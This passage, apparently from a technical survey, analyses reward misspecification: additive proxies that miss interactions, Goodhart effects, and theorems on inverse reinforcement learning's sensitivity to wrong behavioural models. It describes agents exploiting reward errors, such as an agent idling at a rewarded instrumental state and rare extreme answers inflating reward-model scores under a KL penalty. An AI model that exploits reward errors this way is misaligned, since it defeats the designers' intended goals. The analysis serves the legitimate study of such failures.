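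The camping kits show why the choice of distribution matters. If the agent picked the best of n whole kits from the data, the additive model would do almost no harm, because a kit with all four items has both the highest prediction and the highest value. But the hiker is limited to two items, and fewer than 5% of kits in the data contain exactly two. The limit alone makes each of those kits more than twenty times as likely as before. The average error over all the kits is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will do when it must choose among the two-item kits.

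### Proxies that omit whole attributes

The bounds above apply to any kind of error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove stronger results for one kind, in which the reward leaves out some attributes. In their model, a person's utility increases with each of L attributes, while the agent's proxy increases with each of J of them and ignores the rest. A resource constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible.

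By their Theorem 1, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum if the optimization settles, though that minimum might be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every utility level, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least that utility must be compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or brings utility below that level. Provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, this condition holds if and only if optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level.

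Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the results with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is their sum. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The designer puts only the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure. In the simulation, true utility rises at first and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes, and in each case utility ends up below its starting level.

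The best state has all four attributes at 5, for a utility of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, an agent that maximizes the sum of revenue and engagement quality raises both to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero, for a utility of about 14.1. If revenue and engagement quality started at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6, the optimization lowered utility from 18 to about 14.1.

The true utility in this example is additive, so a model that added up all four attributes would lead the agent to the best state. One set of conditions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give for Theorem 2 also requires the true utility to be additive. Their theorems concern missing attributes, so they do not cover a proxy that includes every attribute but omits the interactions between them.

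One step of the reasoning carries over to missing interactions. The agent lowers an unmentioned attribute to its minimum because doing so doesn't reduce the proxy reward. Lowering a mentioned attribute does reduce it, but in a linear model each unit removed reduces it by the same amount, so on a simple budget the agent also lowers that attribute to its minimum, as it did with the right shoes. When the resource constraint is curved, or the model includes diminishing returns, the agent may stop earlier, so a theorem about missing interactions would need further assumptions about the constraint and the model.

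Neth doubts that compactness is the right condition even for missing attributes. It doesn't guarantee that optimization leaves utility lower than it started, because an attribute may reach its lowest level before utility falls that far. In one of his examples, the agent starts at a utility of 4 and ends at about 4.25 after reducing the unmentioned attribute to zero. Compactness also rules out every utility function that has a worst possible value. This excludes the shoe budget and the workshop, where the worst outcome is worth zero, even though an agent can still reduce utility to zero in both.

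Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some unmentioned attribute starts above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Theorem 1 then implies that fully optimizing the proxy leaves things worse than before. The shoe household satisfies a similar condition, since any basket without right shoes is worse than the ten pairs it would have bought. But the additive model includes right shoes, so we need a separate argument to show that it leads the agent to such a basket.

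### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is for a person to keep updating the proxy. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. In the best state, all sensitivities are equal, because otherwise moving resources from a less sensitive attribute to a more sensitive one would raise utility.

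At each step, the person gives the agent a proxy for only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent must hold the others constant. In the content example, revenue and engagement quality start at 3 and have the highest sensitivities, while diversity and well-being start at 6 and have the lowest. Suppose the agent completes each trade before starting the next. Trading revenue against diversity brings both to about 5.2, and trading engagement quality against well-being brings both to about 4.7. Two more trades between the higher and lower attributes bring all four to 5, so the agent reaches the optimum with only two attributes in its proxy at a time.

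The guarantee is weaker if the other attributes aren't held constant. If the agent doesn't waste resources and the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes, small steps improve utility, but the person has to revise the proxy before the agent moves too far. If the agent may waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome.

The remedy depends on what the person can tell the agent. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, each new proxy is the true utility function with the unmentioned attributes fixed at their current levels, so it includes any interaction among the mentioned ones. A person who could supply only current weights would miss a threshold. In the workshop, when safety gets 3.1 units of effort, reducing that effort slightly doesn't change the plan's value, so safety's weight would still be zero just before the plan became worthless. Thresholds also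 violate the convergence result's assumption that utility is smooth and has no increasing returns.

Neth adds that the person must be able to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and that someone who could do so would have little need for a proxy. He suggests instead letting the agent optimize and stopping it when the true value starts to fall, which requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. This rule would have protected the shoe household, where the true value falls from the first dollar moved. It works less well if the effects appear late or have several possible causes.

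### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Agents that act over time can concentrate on a reward error by repeatedly returning to the same state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this with a three-state example. In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number M. After the terminal goal, it returns to the common state. The agent aims to maximize the average reward per step.

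If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average.

Now suppose the learned reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20, or 5, instead of −1. Moving on gives an average learned reward of 105/102, or about 1.03, while staying there gives 5 at every step. The agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore stays there forever, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

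The agent's behaviour changes completely because the average reward is a sum of the three rewards, each weighted by the fraction of time the agent spends in that state. As with the shoe budget, such a sum is largest at a corner of the set of possible choices. In this example the two policies are equally good when the learned reward at the instrumental goal is 100/101, or about 0.99. As the learned reward rises past that value, the agent switches from always leaving the instrumental goal to never leaving it.

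The learned reward is wrong by 6 at the instrumental goal, which is small compared with M but large compared with the 0.97 per step that the best policy earns. The resulting regret is about 1.97, within the uniform bound of 12. The error would look small in data from an agent that behaves well, because such an agent spends only one step out of 102 at the instrumental goal, so the average error over its steps is about 0.06. Optimizing the learned reward raises the share of time spent at the instrumental goal from about 1% to 100%.

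Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this three-state example (Theorem 1). They say a learned reward conflates reward and value if, up to scale and an added constant, it is a weighted average of the true reward and the long-run value of being in each state. Suppose the weight on long-run value is at least some fixed minimum, however small. Then, if M is large enough and ε small enough, any policy that maximizes the learned reward has an average true reward of −1.

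Such an error can come from ordinary preference data. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person would usually prefer a clip of the robot approaching the treasure to one of it moving away, even if it reaches the treasure in neither. The standard learning method assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips, so it may assign reward to the approach itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people's choices between single steps depend on long-run value in this way, the method learns the long-run value instead of the reward. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this leads to the worst outcome whenever M is slightly more than 1.

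They also describe an agent with a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They expect similar failures where highly rewarded states are hard to revisit and valuable but unrewarding states are easy to revisit, though their theorem covers only the three-state case.

This failure comes from the learner's behavioural model, not from a missing interaction. The learner can assign any reward to each of the three states, so its hypothesis space includes the true reward. But the example shows that a designer can't judge how much harm an error in a reward function will do without knowing how often an optimizing agent will encounter that error.

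### When optimizing an imperfect model still helps

Strongly optimizing a reward that contains an error can still increase true value. Suppose the model's score for an outcome is the outcome's true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Selecting outcomes with higher scores then raises true value and error equally on average, so true value keeps rising with the score, but at half the rate.

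Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how much the harm depends on the error's distribution. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose the error is independent of the true value. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the highest scores come almost entirely from extreme errors. As the agent selects for higher scores, the average true value of its picks then returns to that of a random outcome. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

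Developers often try to contain reward errors by penalizing a language model for moving away from its original behaviour. They usually measure this change with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained models give to each answer. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty does not guarantee protection against heavy-tailed errors. If some rare answers have a score of around a million, a model that gives one of them once in a million times raises its average score by about 1 while hardly changing its behaviour. With answers that have more extreme scores, given suitably rarely, the model can reach any average score while the divergence stays as close to zero as one likes.

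They tested two openly available reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only two or three hundredths of a point, with a large increase in divergence. They could not search all possible texts, so more extreme cases could exist.

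Light tails help only if the error is also suitably related to the true value. Kwa and colleagues consider a true value with a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model is right on average at every level of true value, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet a score of 10 is far more likely to come from an outcome worth between −1 and 1 with an error of at least 9 than from an outcome truly worth 10. The average true value of the agent's picks never exceeds 1, however high a score it requires. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that strong optimization lowered true performance, although the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this general kind of dependence between error and true value explains the finding.

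Errors from missing interactions depend on the true value by construction. In the shoe budget, the model's value is 5(L + R) and the true value is 10 times the smaller of L and R, so the error is 5 × |L − R|. This error is zero when every shoe has a match and grows with each unmatched shoe. Results that assume the error is independent of the true value therefore offer little reassurance about an additive model of paired goods.

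Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, asks when an agent should pursue one goal and ignore the others. In his example, a robot believes there is a 50.1% chance that it should spend its time on a square to the left and a 49.9% chance that it should spend it on a square to the right. Each turn on the correct square is worth 1. The robot does best to go left and stay there forever, even though the odds are almost even. Dividing its time would gain nothing and would waste turns moving between the squares.

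The conclusion changes if returns diminish even slightly. If a turn on a square is worth 1/(log k + 1) after k earlier turns there, the best plan returns to both squares infinitely often, as long as neither probability is zero. Compromise also becomes attractive if the robot can reach a square that is worth 0.7 under one goal and 0.5 under the other. Armstrong thinks people fear extreme optimization partly because they know their values have diminishing returns, while the reward functions under discussion are linear. He also requires that the agent consider the true reward function and not give it an unreasonably low probability. An additive learner does not consider the true function when goods are paired.

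Diminishing returns can still limit the damage. Suppose the household's assistant uses the additive model (1/3) log L + (2/3) log R. At the original prices and budget of $60, it buys ten of each shoe, as the household does. If the price of left shoes then falls from $2 to $1, the assistant buys twenty left shoes and ten right shoes, which make ten pairs worth 100. The best plan would be twelve pairs worth 120, so the household loses a sixth of the possible value. With the linear model and equal weights, the assistant would buy sixty left shoes and no right shoes, and the household would lose all of the possible value.

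## What theorems on inverse reinforcement learning show about misspecification

The bounds above assume a reward error of a given size. In inverse reinforcement learning, that size depends on how the learner interprets a person's choices. The error can be large even with unlimited data and an almost perfect fit.

### A close fit to the wrong rewards

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses to take no shoes, a left shoe, a right shoe or both. The true reward is 10 for both shoes and 0 for each other option. The person makes Boltzmann choices at temperature 1, so the probability of each option is proportional to exp(reward). Since e^10 is about 22,026, the person takes both shoes 99.986% of the time and each of the other options about once in 22,000 choices.

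The learner knows all this except the rewards, and its reward model is additive, with one weight per shoe. Under such a model, taking the left shoe and taking the right shoe are independent events, each with odds of e^w, where w is the shoe's weight. Maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable, therefore matches how often the person takes each shoe. The person takes a left shoe under "left" and "both", which together have a share of 1 + e^10, against 2 for "nothing" and "right". So e^w = (e^10 + 1)/2, and

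w ≈ 10 − ln 2 ≈ 9.3.

The learner assigns 9.3 to a single shoe that is worth 0, so the agent would pay up to 9.3 for one. If a shop sells a lone left shoe for 1, the agent predicts a net gain of 8.3 and buys it, and the person loses 1.

The person's choices barely reveal the error. The KL divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's is about 0.0004 nats per choice. The clearest sign would be the person taking nothing, which happens about once in 22,000 choices, but about once in 120 million under the model. But in 1,000 choices, there is an 87% chance that the person takes both shoes every time.

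The table compares pairs of different value. The last column gives the number of choices after which the expected log-likelihood ratio corresponds to odds of 20 to 1 for the true rewards over the additive fit.

| Value of the pair | Fitted value of one shoe | KL divergence per choice (nats) | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.061 | about 50 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 0.021 | about 140 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 0.0004 | about 8,000 |

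As the pair's value V increases, the error grows and becomes harder to detect. For large V, the divergence shrinks roughly in proportion to V × e^(−V), while the error in the value of one shoe grows as V − ln 2. So no bound based only on how well the model predicts these choices can limit the error in the rewards.

Observing a different choice would help far more than collecting more data of the same kind. If the shop offered only a free left shoe or nothing, the person would refuse the shoe half the time, but the model predicts a refusal about once in 11,000 choices. The divergence is then about 4 nats, so one such choice provides, on average, about 10,000 times as much evidence against the model as one of the original choices.

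### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

Misspecification differs from non-identifiability, where several reward functions in the hypothesis space predict the same behaviour. The household's purchases were an example of non-identifiability, because any two weights that sum to 10 fit them equally well.

This can happen even when the additive model is right. If a customer values bread at 4 and milk at 6, but the shop sells them only as a bundle, no number of purchases will reveal the value of each item. Selling the items separately would reveal both values. In the four-option shoe example, by contrast, the data determine both weights, but both are wrong.

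In their longer article, Skalse and Abate define the two problems separately. To study identifiability, they assume the learner has the right behavioural model and group together all reward functions that lead to the same behaviour. Even with unlimited data, the learner may end up with any reward function in the same group as the true one. Whether this matters depends on how the learned reward is used. For example, an assistant that can buy only boxed pairs needs only the sum of the two weights.

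Some differences between reward functions never matter within a given environment. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies (rules for choosing an action in each state) in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by a combination of three changes:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
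- potential shaping, which works like a fair loan. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent might receive 950 on entering a state and repay 1,000 one step later. At the time of the loan, the repayment is worth 950 to the agent, so the loan makes no difference;
- S′-redistribution, which works like a fair bet. It moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

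If people make Boltzmann choices, a learner that assumes this can recover the reward up to fair loans and fair bets, which is enough to rank every policy correctly. The same holds for the maximum causal entropy model, in which people maximize reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. A learner that assumes people act optimally recovers much less. For example, if a person always takes both shoes, this learner can infer only that "both" has the highest reward.

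### How wrong the behavioural model may be

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how far real behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes badly wrong. Let f be the behavioural model the learner assumes and g the one the person follows. Each maps a reward function to a policy. The learner observes the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and finds a reward function R such that f(R) = g(R*).

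They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold for all reward functions in the hypothesis space:

1. If f(R1) = g(R2), then R1 and R2 are at most ε apart. The learner's answer is therefore always within ε of the true reward.
2. If f(R1) = f(R2), then R1 and R2 are at most ε apart. The learner would therefore also be accurate if its behavioural model were correct.
3. Every policy that g can produce is a policy that f can produce. The learner therefore never observes behaviour that is impossible under its model.
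4. f and g are different.

Condition 2 excludes flukes in which the person's behaviour avoids the cases that f does not distinguish. Condition 4 only excludes a correct model, which isn't misspecified.

Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance to measure how far apart two reward functions are. They remove fair loans and fair bets from both functions, scale the resulting functions to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between them. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A function that treats all policies as equally good is 0.5 away from any function that does not. If the four shoe options are the only actions, the additive fit is about 0.30 away from the true reward, even though each ranks "both" first.

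By Theorem 1, an error in the Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy model is tolerable exactly when the person always behaves as the assumed model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward function. A wrong β is tolerable in this sense. If a person's β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, the learner infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, which changes no ranking.

Most real deviations probably don't have this form, so Skalse and Abate also consider behaviour that is only close to the model's predictions. Theorem 2 gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a learner's error to stay within ε whenever the real policy is within δ of the predicted one. The condition is that reward functions more than ε apart always lead to policies more than δ apart. Otherwise, a small deviation could make one reward look like a very different one.

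Theorem 3 shows that no continuous behavioural model meets this requirement for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward lead to small changes in the policy, as in the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. The theorem assumes that the hypothesis space contains every reward function of some fixed size. Linear hypothesis spaces often don't contain all of these functions, but they fail for a similar reason. At β = 1, a person who values tea 0.01 more than coffee chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. A deviation of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference, producing a STARC distance of 1 between the true and inferred rewards.

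Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not solve the problem because, as Skalse and Abate show, a large enough fair loan can bring any small reward up to that size without affecting behaviour. It would help to set both a minimum and a maximum size for the part of the reward that affects the ranking of policies. The maximum matters because people with very strong preferences almost always take their best option, so their choices reveal little about the others, as in the shoe example.

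Theorems 4 and 5 concern the discount factor and the dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead to new states). Suppose a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95, but the correct value is 0.94. The loan of 950 against a repayment of 1,000 is fair at 0.95, so the learner cannot rule out a reward function that includes it. At 0.94, the repayment is worth only 940, so each loan gains 10. An agent that discounts at 0.94 and optimizes this reward has a reason to keep returning to the state that offers the loan. If the loan is large enough, even a tiny error in the discount factor can have this effect.

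Theorem 4 shows that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out ε-robustness for every ε below 0.5. This applies to every behavioural model that fair loans don't affect, provided the agent's actions influence what happens next. Theorem 5 gives the same result for errors in the dynamics. If a learner believes that an action succeeds half the time, it treats adding 1,000 for success and subtracting 1,000 for failure as a fair bet. If the action actually succeeds 51% of the time, the bet is worth 20 on average.

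A smaller hypothesis space can exclude such cases. Skalse and Abate note that if rewards depend only on the state and the action, and not on the result, no two reward functions in the space differ only by a fair bet. This supports using simple reward models, including additive ones, but only if the true reward is in the smaller space. Skalse and Abate also expect most of their negative conclusions to survive such restrictions.

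### A bound that improves with the model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their learner knows the form of the reward function and estimates its unknown parameters θ by maximum likelihood. They measure error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and error in the behavioural model as the KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour.

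The paper's Theorem 2 shows that, for any finite dataset in an environment with continuous actions, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still badly mislead the learner. In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers are better. The person has θ near 0 and so mostly prefers low numbers, but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model, but if the data consist of a single choice of 1, the learner infers that θ is near 1.

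The theorem gives an error of more than half the largest possible squared distance between parameters. This can't hold when the inferred parameter is in the middle of its range, because the true value is then at most half the range away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum. The construction still makes the error about as large as the range allows. Hong and colleagues consider the construction unlikely in practice because the person's bias has to fall exactly on the actions in the dataset.

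Their Theorem 3, the positive result, assumes that a single set of parameters fits best and that both the real and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave in the parameters. Strong log-concavity means that the log-probability of each action curves downward everywhere, with curvature of at least some constant c. The likelihood then has one clear peak, which a small error in the model cannot move far. The expected squared error in the parameters is at most 2/c times the divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states that the person visits. If c = 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the bound is 0.04, which corresponds to an error of 0.2 in a single parameter.

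The value of c can be very small. For additive Boltzmann choices among the four shoe options, c is at most p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking a given shoe. If the possible weights include 9.3, p can be as high as 0.9999, so c is at most 0.00009. A divergence of 0.0004 then allows a squared error of about 9, even if the person's values are additive.

Some policies are not log-concave. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. As θ rises, moving up becomes less attractive and then more attractive again, which log-concavity does not allow.

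Other theorems bound the divergence for specific biases. If the learner has the wrong discount factor, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the mistake, but the constant can be very large. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500 nats. A person who always took the same action would diverge by 1.6 nats from a model that assigned equal probability to all five. The experiments are therefore better evidence than these bounds of how much a realistic bias matters.

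In the first experiments, a simulated person moved through three 8-by-4 grids toward a goal worth 3, but could also stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1 or get trapped in lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer the goal's value, given that it was between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues made the person either underestimate the chance of an unintended move or discount the future too heavily. The reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

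The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations. The simulated players either misjudged the effect of their engines or had not finished learning the game.

For the last experiment, ten people played a simplified version of the game, and Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner modelled human behaviour as a mixture of the imitation policy and a near-optimal one. It inferred the pad's position more accurately when the imitation policy had a larger share. This is encouraging, but the model improved only by including more of the policy that generated the data. A researcher trying to improve a model of human behaviour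 doesn't have that policy to add, and might fix one bias while leaving another in place.

### Why the two sets of results disagree

Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' use of squared distance to compare rewards. If one person assigns tea a reward of 0.01 and coffee 0, and another assigns the reverse, the squared distance between their rewards is only 0.0002, although they rank the drinks in opposite orders. If two people assign tea rewards of 1 and 100, and both assign coffee 0, the squared distance is 9,801, although both would always choose tea. The objection is sound, and Hong and colleagues suggest using better measures in future work.

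But the STARC distance has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't account for how much is at stake. It gives the reversed preference between tea and coffee the largest possible error, although acting on that preference makes the person worse off by only 0.01 per cup. That loss may still matter if the agent orders thousands of cups. The parameter distance is more relevant for a designer who expects the agent to face choices with stakes similar to those in the data.

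Skalse and Abate also dispute the assumptions Hong and colleagues make. They argue that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues treat non-uniqueness as a separate problem and offer their experiments in support of strong log-concavity. The theorems of Skalse and Abate describe the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to rule out robustness, even if the learner would do well with nearly all others.

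The results on the discount factor are compatible, although they look contradictory. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of parameters fits best, which excludes reward functions that differ by a fair loan. In their experiments the learner infers a single number, so no two candidate rewards differ in this way. Skalse and Abate obtain their result by allowing reward functions that do. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from how many reward functions the learner considers. Considering fewer makes errors in the behavioural model less dangerous, but also makes it more likely that the true reward is excluded.

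### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

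Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four simulated grids. The true reward was a weighted sum of terms for lava, reaching a goal and time spent. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from one set of options, and a robot interpreted the demonstration as a choice from a different set. The researchers measured regret relative to a robot that knew the correct set, so regret could be negative if the mistake happened to help.

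The median regret was zero for every type of mistake, but the averages differed widely. When the robot's set contained everything in the person's set plus a better path, the average was 0.228. When the best path was only in the robot's set and the person also had options that the robot did not know about, the average was 2.059 and the maximum was 24.7. In such cases, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. One simulated person had only long paths through lava and chose the least bad one. The robot's set contained shorter and safer paths, so the robot concluded that the person liked lava and long paths.

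A robot can be wrong about which options a person chose from without doing harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from the actual set and the assumed one, and if the robot is as likely to mistake one set for another as the reverse. Each harmful mistake is then offset by an equally helpful one. Their results suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming a large set of options. But in another grid, where the person considered only paths that ended at the goal and the robot assumed they had considered others too, the regret was 0.666.

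A wrong choice set can also create a false interaction, so a learner has to know what was on offer to infer interactions from choices. Suppose the customer who values bread at 4 and milk at 6 can buy them only as a bundle, but the learner assumes that the shop also sells them separately. The customer chooses the bundle over nothing with odds of e^10 to 1. An additive learner gives each item a weight of 10, which doubles the value of the bundle. Because the customer never takes bread or milk alone, a learner with an interaction term infers that each has little or negative value without the other.

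### When the true reward is outside the hypothesis space

The guarantees in these papers all assume that the learner can represent the true reward. Skalse and Abate allow any hypothesis space that contains it, Hong and colleagues assume that true parameters exist, and Freedman and colleagues include the true weights among those the robot considers possible. All three papers vary the learner's assumptions about behaviour or options. In the four-option shoe example, those assumptions are correct but the hypothesis space does not contain the true reward, so none of the guarantees applies.

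One could try to bring the example within the theory by treating the interaction as a quirk of behaviour. Suppose we declare that the person's true reward is 5 per shoe, and that g is whatever rule turns this reward into the observed choices. Condition 3 then fails. Under an additive Boltzmann model the two shoes are independent, so

P(both) × P(nothing) = P(left) × P(right).

For this person, the left side is e^10, or about 22,000, times the right side. Dividing the logarithm of that ratio by β gives the four-outcome test for an interaction, 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10. The result is not zero, so no additive weights can produce these choice probabilities.

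What happens next depends on the algorithm, and Skalse and Abate deliberately leave this open. A learner that requires an exact match finds no reward function, which at least alerts the designer. Freedman and colleagues recommend a safe default policy when a robot observes a choice that it considered impossible. But a Boltzmann model gives every available option some probability, so only the long-run frequencies of choices can be impossible, not any single choice. A maximum likelihood learner does not stop either. With unlimited data, it converges to the weights whose predicted choices are closest to the observed ones in KL divergence, even if the rewards themselves are far off, which is how it arrives at 9.3 for a single shoe.

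A more flexible behavioural model could satisfy condition 3 without solving the problem. The learner could fit the observed choices exactly by inferring that the person values each shoe at 5 but chooses oddly, and the agent would still buy lone shoes. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner biased toward simple explanations cannot recover both the reward and the behavioural model from a single dataset.

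As with the household's purchases, an additive model can fit perfectly and still be wrong, even when the data determine both weights. Suppose a shop sells left shoes singly but right shoes only as part of a pair. A person can buy nothing, a left shoe or both shoes, with true rewards of 0, 0 and 10. Weights of 0 for the left shoe and 10 for the right reproduce the person's choice probabilities exactly, so no test of fit on this shop's data could reveal a problem. If the shop later offers a lone right shoe at a cost of 1, the agent buys it, because the additive form forces the learner to value a lone right shoe at 10 even though the choices contain no information about that value.

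## Whether people's judgments and choices are in fact non-additive

Leaving an interaction out of a reward model does harm only if people's values contain one, and the examples so far were constructed to include one. Researchers have looked for interactions in real ratings and choices, mostly by checking whether a flexible model predicts the data better than an additive model does. The improvement is usually small, and it can have causes other than people's values.

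### How reviewers combine separate scores

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study how people combine scores on separate criteria into an overall score. Hotel guests on Tripadvisor, for example, often rate the service, the location and four other aspects of a stay, as well as the stay as a whole. Kitch and Shah assume only that the overall score never falls when a criterion score rises. This assumption allows thresholds, curves and many kinds of interaction.

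Their algorithm fits a function of this kind to the data, with a penalty for its distance from the nearest linear function. The function can take any non-decreasing shape when the penalty has zero weight, and must be linear when the weight is infinite. The algorithm tries 20 weights on three quarters of the training data and keeps the one that best predicts the remaining quarter. The table gives the mean squared error on further ratings not used in the fitting.

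| Ratings | Number | Error of linear model | Error of flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, all guests | 332,349 | 0.245 | 0.217 |
| Hotels, business trips | 197,031 | 0.209 | 0.192 |
| Hotels, couples | 302,894 | 0.176 | 0.161 |
| Hotels, families | 371,185 | 0.219 | 0.200 |
| Conference papers, 2023 | 13,212 | 1.518 | 1.491 |
| Conference papers, 2024 | 28,028 | 1.531 | 1.462 |
| Conference papers, 2025 | 46,748 | 1.280 | 1.257 |
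| Designs for a space robot | 3,850 | 0.893 | 0.893 |

For hotels, the flexible model reduces the error by 8 to 12%, and all four differences are statistically significant. The differences for the other datasets are not significant, but that may only be because those datasets are too small.

Most of the remaining error comes from guests who give the same six scores but different overall ratings, a difference that no function of the scores can predict. Kitch and Shah estimate this part as the lowest error that any non-decreasing function could achieve on the test ratings, then subtract it. For all guests, that leaves an error of 0.041 for the linear model and 0.013 for the flexible one, a reduction of 69%. For the three types of trip, the reduction is 54 to 61%. The linear model therefore predicts the next guest's rating almost as well as the flexible one, but describes much less accurately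 how guests combine their scores on average.

The hotel data don't show that the criteria interact. When the other criteria are fixed at three stars, better service or a better location raises the overall rating most at the low end of the scale, and going from four stars to five makes almost no difference. An additive model with diminishing returns could represent this pattern. Kitch and Shah compare their algorithm with a linear model, so some or all of its gain over that model may come from nonlinear effects of individual criteria.

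The evidence for an interaction is stronger in peer review. Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference. Reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and give an overall rating from 0 to 10. In the fitted function, one more point on a criterion raises the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other two scores are 1 or 2, but by about 1.2 when they are 3 or 4. The algorithm selected a penalty weight of zero, and the linear model had the largest error of the models fitted at different weights.

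Reviewers may still be adding up their scores. Suppose a reviewer adds two criterion scores, squares the sum and divides by 10 to get the overall rating. Raising one score from 1 to 2 then adds 0.5 to the rating if the other score is 1, and 1.1 if it is 4. This apparent interaction comes entirely from how the reviewer uses the rating scale. An agent that maximized the sum would choose the same paper as one that maximized the rating. The two would differ only over gambles, as with Bacchus and Grove's healthy and wealthy agent. No such rescaling works for shoes, because no additive function ranks the options correctly.

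Pooling reviewers can also create an apparent interaction. If reviewers who give high criterion scores also spread their overall ratings more widely, the combined data will show the same steepening even if every reviewer uses a weighted sum. The median review is about 0.8 points from the rating the fitted function implies, so reviewers may well differ in how they combine scores. Some may decide on the overall rating first and then choose criterion scores to match it.

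Kitch and Shah also prove that even additive models with curves, a rescaled output and product terms cannot fit some non-decreasing functions. They describe the resulting error as equal to that of random guessing "up to a constant factor", but when the number of score levels is a multiple of four, their proof guarantees only that the mean squared error is at least about 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a typical error of about 0.015. The true minimum may be larger, but the theorem doesn't show that the loss is serious for real reviewers.

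### Interactions in fifteen million moral decisions

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for interactions in data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should kill. They used 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car has to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

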